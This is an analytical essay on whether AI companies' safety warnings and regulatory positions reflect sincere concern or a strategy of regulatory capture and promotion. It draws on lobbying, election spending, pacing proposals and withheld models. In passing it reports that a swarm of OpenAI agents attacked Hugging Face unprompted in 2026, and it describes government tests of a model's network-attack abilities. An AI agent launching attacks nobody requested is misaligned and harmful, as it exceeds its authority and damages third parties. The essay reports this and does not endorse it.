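| Anthropic: election spending, 2026 | Varies by candidate | Would bind it along with its rivals | Funds supporters of stronger safeguards | Not applicable |
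| Brockman: election spending, 2026 | Varies by candidate | No, light rules would suit OpenAI | Funds opponents of state laws | Not applicable |

### Licences in Washington, lighter rules in Brussels

On 16 May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license the most capable AI systems and revoke the licences of companies that broke the rules. He added that the rules should not slow down start-ups or open-source projects.

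A month later *Time* published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act. In it, OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not inherently high-risk. Being classed as high-risk would have brought strict duties. The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat these systems as inherently high-risk. In May 2023 Altman had said in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, but he took this back within days.

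Altman wanted licences for systems more powerful than GPT-3, and a person could sincerely fear those systems and still think the European categories made no sense. But the licence was only an idea, while the Act was a real bill that would cover products OpenAI was already selling. Two years after his 2023 testimony, Altman told senators that it would be "disastrous" for America's lead if companies needed government approval before releasing a model. The 2023 testimony is therefore weak evidence that he was concerned. It is also weak evidence that OpenAI wanted licences to shut out its rivals, because a company with that aim would have kept asking for them.

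### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and they could have been sued if a model contributed to a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI said that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill would drive talent out of California. Meta's opposition was consistent with its long-standing view that fears of an AI takeover were exaggerated. Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered his company, xAI. The company was then well behind the leaders, so it might have benefited from a law that slowed everyone.

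Anthropic said in July 2024 that it would support SB 1047 only with amendments. It wanted the state to penalise companies mainly after their models had caused harm, and it opposed the new agency the bill would have created. Legislators made many of the changes, and in August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

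This episode does not fit the theory of regulatory capture well, because Anthropic asked for officials to have fewer powers over all the leading companies, including itself. It fits better with a wish to avoid regulation, or with honest doubts about whether officials could judge safety plans before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic published its letters, so the public could see what it had asked for. More than 100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill, which suggests many people who understood the technology did not share their employers' objections.

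SB 53, the narrower bill that Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Its main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly before it passed, and OpenAI said afterwards that it could "live with it". Anthropic's support counts in its favour, because its rivals kept quiet or lobbied against the bill. But Anthropic also acknowledged that the law would mostly formalise what leading developers already did, so *C* was small and its support is weak evidence of how much it would give up for safety.

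Nathan Calvin, whose group Encode campaigned for SB 53, says that a sheriff's deputy came to his home that summer with a subpoena from OpenAI. The company was demanding his private messages with California legislators, among other things. OpenAI replied that it wanted to know who was funding Encode, which had sided with Musk in his lawsuit. Whatever the reason, a company that hoped SB 53 would pass would have had little to gain by demanding such messages from one of the bill's main supporters.

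New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that its large fines for technical breaches might endanger smaller companies. Alex Bores, the assembly member who co-wrote the bill, replied that the bill did not apply to them. Governor Kathy Hochul then brought the act closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the result. A few months after Clark criticized this safety bill for its effect on small companies, Anthropic's critics made the same argument against him.

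### Chips, and a power that hit its supporter

Anthropic has consistently supported strict limits on exports of advanced chips to China. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei backed three bills on the subject in November 2026. Anthropic buys chips and does not sell them, so the limits do it little harm and slow down its Chinese competitors. Its support is therefore poor evidence that it fears catastrophe, though Amodei's argument that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first also supports the limits. Nvidia, which loses sales because of the limits, opposes them, and in 2025 it accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" about smugglers who hid chips in fake baby bumps.

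On 10 June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory tests of advanced models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 1 July, after the company added more safeguards.

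The federal order that forced Anthropic to withdraw its best products is weak evidence about Amodei's motives, because he had asked for a testing law and could hardly have expected the order. It is better evidence that Anthropic has not captured the federal government. A captured government would not have issued the order while also fighting the company in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

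### "Regulatory capture based on fear-mongering"

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation on 14 October 2025, in reply to an essay by Clark about being both hopeful and afraid. He said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*) and was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

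Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder, he said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects and had explained its few differences with facts. He said the company would have preferred a single federal standard and supported SB 53 only because Congress was moving too slowly. Clark compared the law to labels on food and medicine, and thought simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help the whole industry. He also wanted to avoid the kind of harsh reaction he believed had held back nuclear power.

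The details of SB 53 mostly support Clark, since hardly any start-up has revenue above the law's $500 million threshold. State legislators also introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, many on matters unrelated to Anthropic, such as deepfakes.

Sacks made a better argument in August 2026, after leaving the White House job. He warned that an AI regulator would become a "DMV for AI", where models would wait in line for approval as American drivers do for licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, describes the exchange. The investor Gavin Baker had claimed on a podcast that Amodei once said Anthropic might end up as the only private company in the world. Anthropic's head of communications called the claim "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei replied that his company tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow the leading developers and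 help smaller competitors, and pointed to exemptions for companies with low revenue or small training budgets.

Those exemptions don't fully answer Sacks, who says Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to distribute. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer can't then recall it or monitor its use. A rule that requires lasting control over a model would therefore burden developers of open-weight models, whatever their size, much more than Anthropic. Amodei says he wants rules that allow open-weight models, but outsiders can't judge this until someone drafts the relevant clause.

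Kahn thinks Sacks exaggerates how much regulation reduces competition. Restaurants must comply with many safety rules, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. He grants that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow. But restaurants are cheap to open, and competition may be more fragile in an industry whose leading firms spend billions on computing power.

People who make this charge also have interests. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and in November 2025 the *New York Times* counted 449 companies with ties to AI among his investments. He denied any conflict of interest and had obtained ethics waivers for his government work. An investor in start-ups gains if the government doesn't regulate them, while an established company may gain from regulation. The accusation could still be correct, but Sacks's confidence in it is about as reliable as Clark's confidence in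 the reply.

### Money on both sides

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on American elections), began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported at the time that the network would follow Sacks's approach to regulation. According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million together. The network wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws.

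On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to three super PACs that favour stronger safeguards, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Amodei gave $1 million of his own.

These sums are large for politics but small for the donors. Anthropic's annualized revenue was roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025, so its gift was less than a day's revenue. The Brockmans gave less than a tenth of 1% of the value of his stake in OpenAI, and Amodei gave a far smaller share of the value of his own stake. Outsiders can learn very little about anyone's sincerity from these gifts, because a cynic on either side would think the money well spent if it had even a small chance of changing the law in their favor.

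The donations reveal more about who expects to gain from regulation. Leading the Future's side argues that regulation entrenches the established companies. If that were true, Brockman would have a financial reason to want more regulation, because OpenAI is one of the most established. His donation suggests that he expects such rules to hurt OpenAI more than they help it, or that he opposes them on principle. People at the top of two leading developers are paying to defeat each other's candidates, which makes it hard to believe that the leading developers are working together to capture their regulators.

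The largest fight was over Bores, who ran for Congress in New York in June 2026. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Fortune (2026) puts the support at $19 million, apparently because it includes other pro-safety groups. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher told the two companies that he would not be taking his cues "from either of you".

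Stan cites a total of $79 million across 68 congressional seats, while Gage uses a tracker that shows $72.3 million. Of Gage's total, groups that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million and their opponents spent $44.4 million. Most of the Republicans whom either camp supported in close races lost. But Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, where it could hardly change the result. That spending makes more sense as a way to earn the gratitude of future legislators, which Stigler would have expected an industry to buy.

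Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats both camps as part of the same problem. It counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups with ties to the industry, and argues that such sums drown out ordinary voters. The Center campaigns for limits on political spending, so its conclusion is unsurprising. But its objection would apply to Anthropic's money even if all the company's warnings were true and sincere.

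### What companies tell regulators in writing

Companies can also capture a regulator by supplying most of its information. Before an American agency issues a rule, it usually has to invite written comments from the public and consider them. In a November 2026 study, Tran and colleagues examined the evidence in such comments. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal consultations on AI and kept 2,664 after removing very short ones, form letters and unreadable files. They then used AI models to extract the sources each comment cited and help classify them.

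In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. University comments cited about eight times as many research articles as business comments, which mostly cited websites. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical evidence, we would expect their comments to contain the most.

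Businesses were also no more likely than others to cite their own work. More than half of all commenters did so at least once, but 38 organisations, including companies, civil society groups and universities, produced 55% of these self-citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed, though the researchers present that figure as a lead for further study.

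Tran and colleagues conclude that companies probably don't capture AI regulation through public comments alone. They also note that industry often demands "evidence-based policymaking" but submits little evidence itself, and that the demand may be a way to delay rules. However, the study puts every kind of company that commented into one business category, so it can't show how OpenAI or Anthropic compares with the rest. The number of citations also doesn't measure how good an argument is. And companies may prefer to make persuasive arguments to officials in meetings, where researchers and rivals can't see them.

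### Asking everyone to slow down

In September 2026 the heads of the leading developers began to ask for more drastic measures than published frameworks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow how fast they make AI more capable, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because that July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He proposed that every leading company admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic was already promising to do, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and speed limits, and that governments then seek a deal with authoritarian states.

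In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responds that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei asked every company to slow down. It was also preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. The leader has something to gain from a general slowdown. If a rival is six months behind and every company halves its pace, the rival needs a year to reach the leader's current level, and the leader can sell the better product for twice as long. Amodei wrote that coordination would allow time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage.

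He also wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying them for that purpose to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He may well be right, but in 2023 Anthropic was behind OpenAI and raising money to catch up, so his commercial interest in a slowdown changed at about the same time as his scientific opinion of one.

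According to Karpf, Altman and Musk both responded favourably, although a slowdown that kept the companies in their current positions would have hurt them. Perhaps they were worried too, or perhaps they saw no harm in agreeing to something that might never happen. An agreement between competitors to limit what they produce may break competition law, and Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need the government's help. That request fits Stigler's account, since a cartel works best when the state enforces it, but a treaty to prevent a real catastrophe would need enforcement just as much.

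A company gives better evidence of sincerity when it acts before anyone else has agreed to. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports two such steps, which Amodei announced on 30 November. Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, and it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones. The 14-day wait is short, though it matters more if AI is improving as fast as Amodei believes. The longer delay presumably costs Anthropic significant money, but outsiders can't tell how much of that delay the company needed anyway for technical reasons.

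The essay that Amodei published that day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace overall. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not shield a company from liability. A company seeking regulatory capture would want a single federal law that overrode stricter states and protected compliant firms from lawsuits. Amodei's positions could cost Anthropic a great deal, so they are better evidence of concern than the company's support for SB 53. The evidence will be stronger if Anthropic keeps to these positions when Congress has a bill to amend.

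### OpenAI's limits and the argument over a yardstick

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

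OpenAI says that it paused its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and that without shared rules cautious companies fall behind. That is a good reason to want limits, but a company that cared only about not losing would have the same reason. Brockman's position is particularly awkward because he signed a proposal for binding restraint in the same month that a network he had helped to fund finished spending tens of millions of dollars to elect opponents of strict regulation. He might answer that he wants a few firm limits on superintelligence and light rules for everything else, but the proposal has not yet become a bill he could support.

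The two men suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 in natural logarithms and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

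Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the measure on 22 November and published the company's own scores. He expected new and unpredictable abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki admits that the scores show competitors where OpenAI stands, but says that the need for shared safety measures matters more. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted its leaders, thanked the company and said it had shared more than Anthropic.

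The choice of measure could also determine which company has to stop first. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 140. If one splits the passage into 140 tokens, its loss per token is 1.0. If the other splits it into 200, its loss per token is 0.7, so it would reach a limit of 0.7 while the first still appeared to be well above it. A limit based only on loss per token would therefore stop Anthropic before OpenAI. Pachocki did propose using other measurements as well, and measuring loss per word or per character would remove this problem.

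Anthropic answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game and push companies towards reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives an example of what such a limit would miss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

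Kaplan's objection is probably right, though he has an obvious interest in rejecting a measure that a rival chose and that might stop his company, Anthropic, first. People with no models to sell have made similar criticisms. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) want a slowdown urgently, but in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* they say that companies could cheat. For example, a developer could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z, and it would predict ordinary text badly enough to stay within the limit. They conclude that a cap on perplexity would be better than nothing but worse than other ways to slow AI down.

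## Products held back as too dangerous, and risk in advertising

Limits like the ones OpenAI and Anthropic are arguing over would bind every developer, but a company can also hold back alone by refusing to sell something it has already built. It loses sales, but it also tells customers, recruits and investors that it has made something unusually powerful, so critics have often treated such refusals as advertising.

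### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs. The company did not release the full model, citing concerns about "malicious applications" in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It instead published a much smaller version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 1,558 million in the full one.

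Academics who study language processing mostly reacted badly to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. According to Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, they complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only to attract the media. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

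In May OpenAI replaced its refusal with what it called a "staged release". It published increasingly large versions while selected research institutions studied the model, and released the full one in November, almost nine months after the announcement.

OpenAI lost no sales by delaying GPT-2, because it had no products. The delay brought it a great deal of press coverage a few weeks before it set up its for-profit arm and five months before Microsoft invested $1 billion. Nobody has shown that the coverage attracted the money. But a company unconcerned about misuse would also have had much to gain and little to lose by withholding the model, so the decision is weak evidence that OpenAI was worried.

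The danger did not materialise with this model. OpenAI's research partners confirmed that people could find its text as credible as *New York Times* articles. But when OpenAI released the full version, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. The delay probably wasn't the reason, because *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that OpenAI already knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model. OpenAI also expected misuse to become more likely as models became more reliable. Criminals have since used much better models for fraud, so OpenAI was roughly right about the technology, although its warning about this model came several years early.

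In MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, doubted that the exercise had needed so much fanfare, while Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, defended it as a precedent. It makes sense to practise caution on a model that is probably harmless, but if a company publicises it heavily, people may take its next warning less seriously.

### The first Claude, and a quarrel at OpenAI

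Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Anthropic wanted to avoid a race in which an impressive public chatbot would add to the hype about AI and make rivals hurry.

Nobody knows how much the delay cost Anthropic. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within two months, so being first might have been worth billions. But Anthropic was a small company, just over a year old, and might have been able to serve only a fraction of that many users.

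The delay brought Anthropic hardly any publicity while it lasted, since few people had heard of Claude, so it is better evidence of concern than OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. However, Anthropic began describing its restraint in public at about the time it started selling the model. Other companies started the race Anthropic had feared, and its pitch to investors that spring shows that it soon joined them.

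CSET's October 2023 report on costly signals praised Anthropic for holding back its product until another company had released a similarly capable one. It contrasted this with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's launch seemed to have set off. Helen Toner, a co-author of the report, was then on OpenAI's board and had no obvious commercial reason to praise a rival, so her judgement is more credible than the same praise from an Anthropic investor.

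The *New York Times* reported that Altman criticised the paper and discussed removing Toner from the board. The board dismissed him the following month. According to Fortune (2024), Toner later said that the conflict had reached a crisis point after the paper appeared. The paper may have hastened the dismissal, but she attributed it to years of earlier behaviour by Altman, after which the four directors who voted for it "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

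Few people would have read a think tank's comparison of two product launches without the dispute on OpenAI's board. But Altman thought it could seriously damage OpenAI, which suggests that he considered a reputation for caution valuable. If he was right, a company can gain from holding a product back even if it doesn't believe the product is dangerous.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release, saying the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its Project Glasswing gave access to launch partners such as Amazon Web Services and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic expected others to soon have models with similar abilities, and wanted the partners to repair their systems first.

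Anthropic has never fully ended the restriction, but the public soon got access to a similar model. ForkLog reports that in June the company opened Fable 5 to all users. This model has the same foundation as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but more safeguards. Anthropic has since extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the latest version is still available only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists.

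Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model. Cravath (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had just passed $30 billion, so the credits were worth less than a day and a half of sales. They also cost Anthropic less than their face value, because it sets the price. Once the credits run out, partners pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

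Anthropic may have lost more in forgone sales. Two months of revenue at that rate is $5 billion, so waiting until June cost about $50 million for every 1% that a general release would have added to sales. Outsiders don't know that percentage, or whether Anthropic had enough chips to offer such an expensive model to everyone. If it didn't, it gave up much less than it seemed to.

The announcement brought a great deal of publicity at a convenient time. At the start of that month, Anthropic had disclosed revenue higher than OpenAI's for the first time, and it would soon be selling shares. It also published a 244-page account of the model's abilities and risks, which it had never done for a model it was not selling commercially, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports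 that the linguist Emily Bender told the BBC such warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that draws attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

Critics also objected that Anthropic had given no error rates. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the people who could fix them, but not how many of its reports were false alarms. If a model reports 20,000 flaws and 2,000 are real, it has found thousands, but programmers must check all 20,000 reports and discard 18,000 of them. Without the false-alarm rate, it is hard to judge how useful Mythos is for defence. The rate matters less for judging the danger, because an attacker can try each supposed flaw automatically and may need only one that works.

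Governments wanted someone other than Anthropic to check its claims. Britain's AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos and had run similar tests on AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute called the model a step up in a field that was already improving fast. Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders or security monitoring, as The Decoder points out, so it is unclear how the model would do against a well-protected company.

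In May the institute tested a newer version, which completed the same attack in six of ten attempts and another, previously unsolved, in three of ten. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the newer version also outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six on the first attack might be luck. But a model with no real ability couldn't complete a 32-step network takeover by luck.

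The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, denies that the newest models are a sudden jump. It cites a forecast from early 2025 that the best models would score 87% on a test of software engineering by early 2026. Mythos scored 93% and the other leading models about 80%. Mythos was therefore only slightly above the forecast, though its failure rate of 7% was about a third of the other models'. If the Forum is right, competitors would have caught up fairly soon whatever Anthropic did, so the restriction could only allow time for repairs, which is all Anthropic had claimed it would do.

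Later findings also support the claim that the model was powerful. In July Anthropic published two results that Mythos had helped to produce, which the cryptographer Matthew Green describes in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026). One was an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. The other was a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. These results are strong evidence because other experts can check the mathematics, but they do not confirm the thousands of software flaws.

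The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner to its agents' attack on Hugging Face that month. The attack involved a different company's models, but it is strong evidence that AI hacking was a real danger in 2026.

So the evidence supports Anthropic's warning fairly well, but it does not show why Anthropic gave it. As the law firm Stephenson Harwood notes, the British testers' task was to measure the model's abilities, not to judge the company's motives.

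### The cryptographic results of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms in their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), and said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries. They had already told the American government and consulted it about what to disclose.

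In November Anthropic had privately shown several cryptographers a different discovery, a theoretical attack on two standards designed to withstand quantum computers. *Nature* then ran a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough, and a cryptic tweet directed people to the website of a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. In *How to Respond Not if but When*, Knodel (2026) notes the irony that people took the existence of a group created to give measured advice as proof of a catastrophe. When Anthropic published the attack on 30 November, the group found that it would take more computation than known attacks.

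Walsh (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn’t break anything*, accused Anthropic of causing a week of panic over a result with no practical consequences. Security staff had to drop other work to answer worried customers and journalists. Walsh was right that the published attack did not threaten today's encryption, but his charge that the panic was deliberate is harder to support, because Anthropic had shown the work to outside experts before publishing it and the most prominent rumours were about things it had not claimed.

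His dismissal looked premature the next day. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the American government's secret communications, told operators of the most sensitive networks to move to the newer standards faster, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who works on cryptography, told Newsweek that such a warning was "quite rare".

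Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed a day later that the discovery was new and valid, and that it affected algorithms in current use. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness. The agency kept its 2030 deadline for moving the most important systems to new standards.

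The NCSC's confirmation is valuable because the agency sells no AI and would be embarrassed to endorse a false alarm. But it is not fully independent, because the agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Nobody outside government and the two companies can yet check how serious the weakness is. bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a report that the research did not break the encryption used in online finance.

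Anthropic and OpenAI gave up scientific credit but, as far as anyone knows, no product. They said they would add safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop such attacks, and these may annoy some legitimate customers. They also promised to move their own systems to the newer standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than planned. A company that privately thought the weakness trivial would have little reason to do this, unless it wanted to look consistent.

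The secrecy itself attracted publicity. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes how speculation grew increasingly dire in the absence of details. Bitcoin plunged and the shares of cybersecurity companies soared, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). But OpenAI and Anthropic used their statement to calm people down, and by issuing it together, they gave up the chance to look more advanced than each other. We would not expect either choice from a company trying to get as much attention as possible.

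The statement did serve one obvious interest, because it argued against restricting cryptographic research at American AI companies on the ground that other countries' laboratories could make the same discoveries. That may be true, and many cryptographers would agree, but a company that wanted to keep doing the research would say the same thing. The government's role makes motives even harder to judge, because outsiders cannot tell how much of the secrecy the companies chose.

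### Telling caution from promotion

A large company can easily gain more from publicity than it loses by delaying a product. Suppose a company with $30 billion in annual revenue has a new model that would bring in $100 million a month, and holds it back for two months. If most customers buy it later, the company might lose only $50 million of the $200 million it would have earned. If the publicity raises its overall sales by just 1%, it gains $300 million a year, so it would gladly delay the model even if it saw no danger.

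Four kinds of evidence would help outsiders to tell the difference. The table shows how much of it they have for each case.

| Case | Outside check on the danger | Sales given up | Terms for partners | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Research partners studied it and other groups replicated it | None | Free, for research | Weeks before OpenAI set up its for-profit arm |
| First Claude | Rivals did race after ChatGPT | Possibly large | A few companies tested it early | Little publicity until the launch |
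| Mythos Preview | British government tests | Unknown | Partners pay after free credits | Same month as record revenue figures |
| Cryptographic results | American and British agencies, in secret | None known | No known partners | 16 days after Anthropic's shares began trading |

Outside verification can expose an invented danger, but it can't show why a company disclosed a real one. It works best when the testers can publish unflattering results. A company that gives early access to testers who might call its model ordinary risks some embarrassment, which a company interested only in promotion would rather avoid.

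To estimate the sales a company gave up by holding a product back, outsiders would need to know how much customers wanted it and whether the company could have supplied it. Companies know both but rarely publish either. If a company had spare chips and signed orders and still waited, that would be strong evidence that its concern was sincere. A company that was short of chips may have had to delay the release anyway and called the delay a precaution.

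How a company chooses partners helps show whether its concern is sincere, because a model is equally dangerous whoever pays for it. A cautious company would choose partners by how much critical software they maintain and how well they can guard the model, and would turn away rich customers who failed on either count. A company using the danger as advertising would offer access as a privilege to its best customers. Glasswing is consistent with both, because firms like Amazon run much of the internet and also do a great deal of business with Anthropic. Anthropic also included open-source maintainers, who have little to spend, and this counts in its favour, though a list of the applicants it refused would be more useful evidence.

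The timing of warnings is easier to check, but also to misread. Suppose a company launches a model every 60 days, and critics count any warning that comes within a week before or after a launch. Those periods cover 15 of every 60 days, so even if the company issued warnings at random, a quarter of them would be counted. Warnings about a particular model also naturally come when the company announces it. Warnings that come between launches, or that concern a defect in a product already on sale, are better evidence of concern because they don't promote a new product.

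The same questions apply to companies that release powerful models freely and call the danger exaggerated. They win customers and goodwill by doing so, and outsiders should ask who checked that the models were safe.

### Worry as a brand

A company that holds back a product at least risks losing some sales, but it doesn't take that risk when it advertises its worries, as Anthropic did in July 2026 with an ad about "hard questions". Rob Bensinger, who has worked for years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and fears AI catastrophe himself, objected to Anthropic using the danger of catastrophe to improve its image.

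His complaint applies even if Anthropic is sincere. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone might welcome any advertisement that warned people. But viewers may come to trust the company that raised the questions, without asking whether it has answers. If people come to associate such warnings with a brand, they may also discount them from someone with nothing to sell.

A cynical company pays as much for advertising space as a sincere one, so an ad about the risks of AI reveals very little about motive. It does suggest that Anthropic's marketers, unlike those at airlines, expect a company's worry about its own technology to appeal to the people they want to reach.

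An advertisement would be better evidence of concern if it included something a marketing department would rather leave out, such as Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic still had no plan for controlling superintelligence.

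## Promises checked against conduct

A company that advertises its worries about AI catastrophe hasn't committed itself to anything. Once it promises to act on them, outsiders can compare its conduct with the promise. But they learn little about its sincerity while the promise is easy to keep, because a company with no interest in safety would keep it too, to protect its reputation.

Suppose breaking a promise would cost any company 5 in lost trust, and a sincere company also values the resulting safety at 6. If keeping the promise costs 3, both kinds of company will keep it. If the cost rises to 8, only the sincere company will. At 15, even the sincere company will break it. Call the cost of keeping the promise *K*, the penalty for breaking it *P* and the value that a sincere company puts on the safety *V*. Keeping the promise distinguishes the two companies only when

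*P* < *K* < *P* + *V*

Competition can make a promise much harder to keep, since a month's delay hurts a company more when a rival is close behind. A company that breaks a promise may therefore have meant it at the time, though it has less of an excuse if the promise was easy to keep.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary promises to the White House about testing, security and openness. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The government set up no system for checking whether the companies kept their promises.

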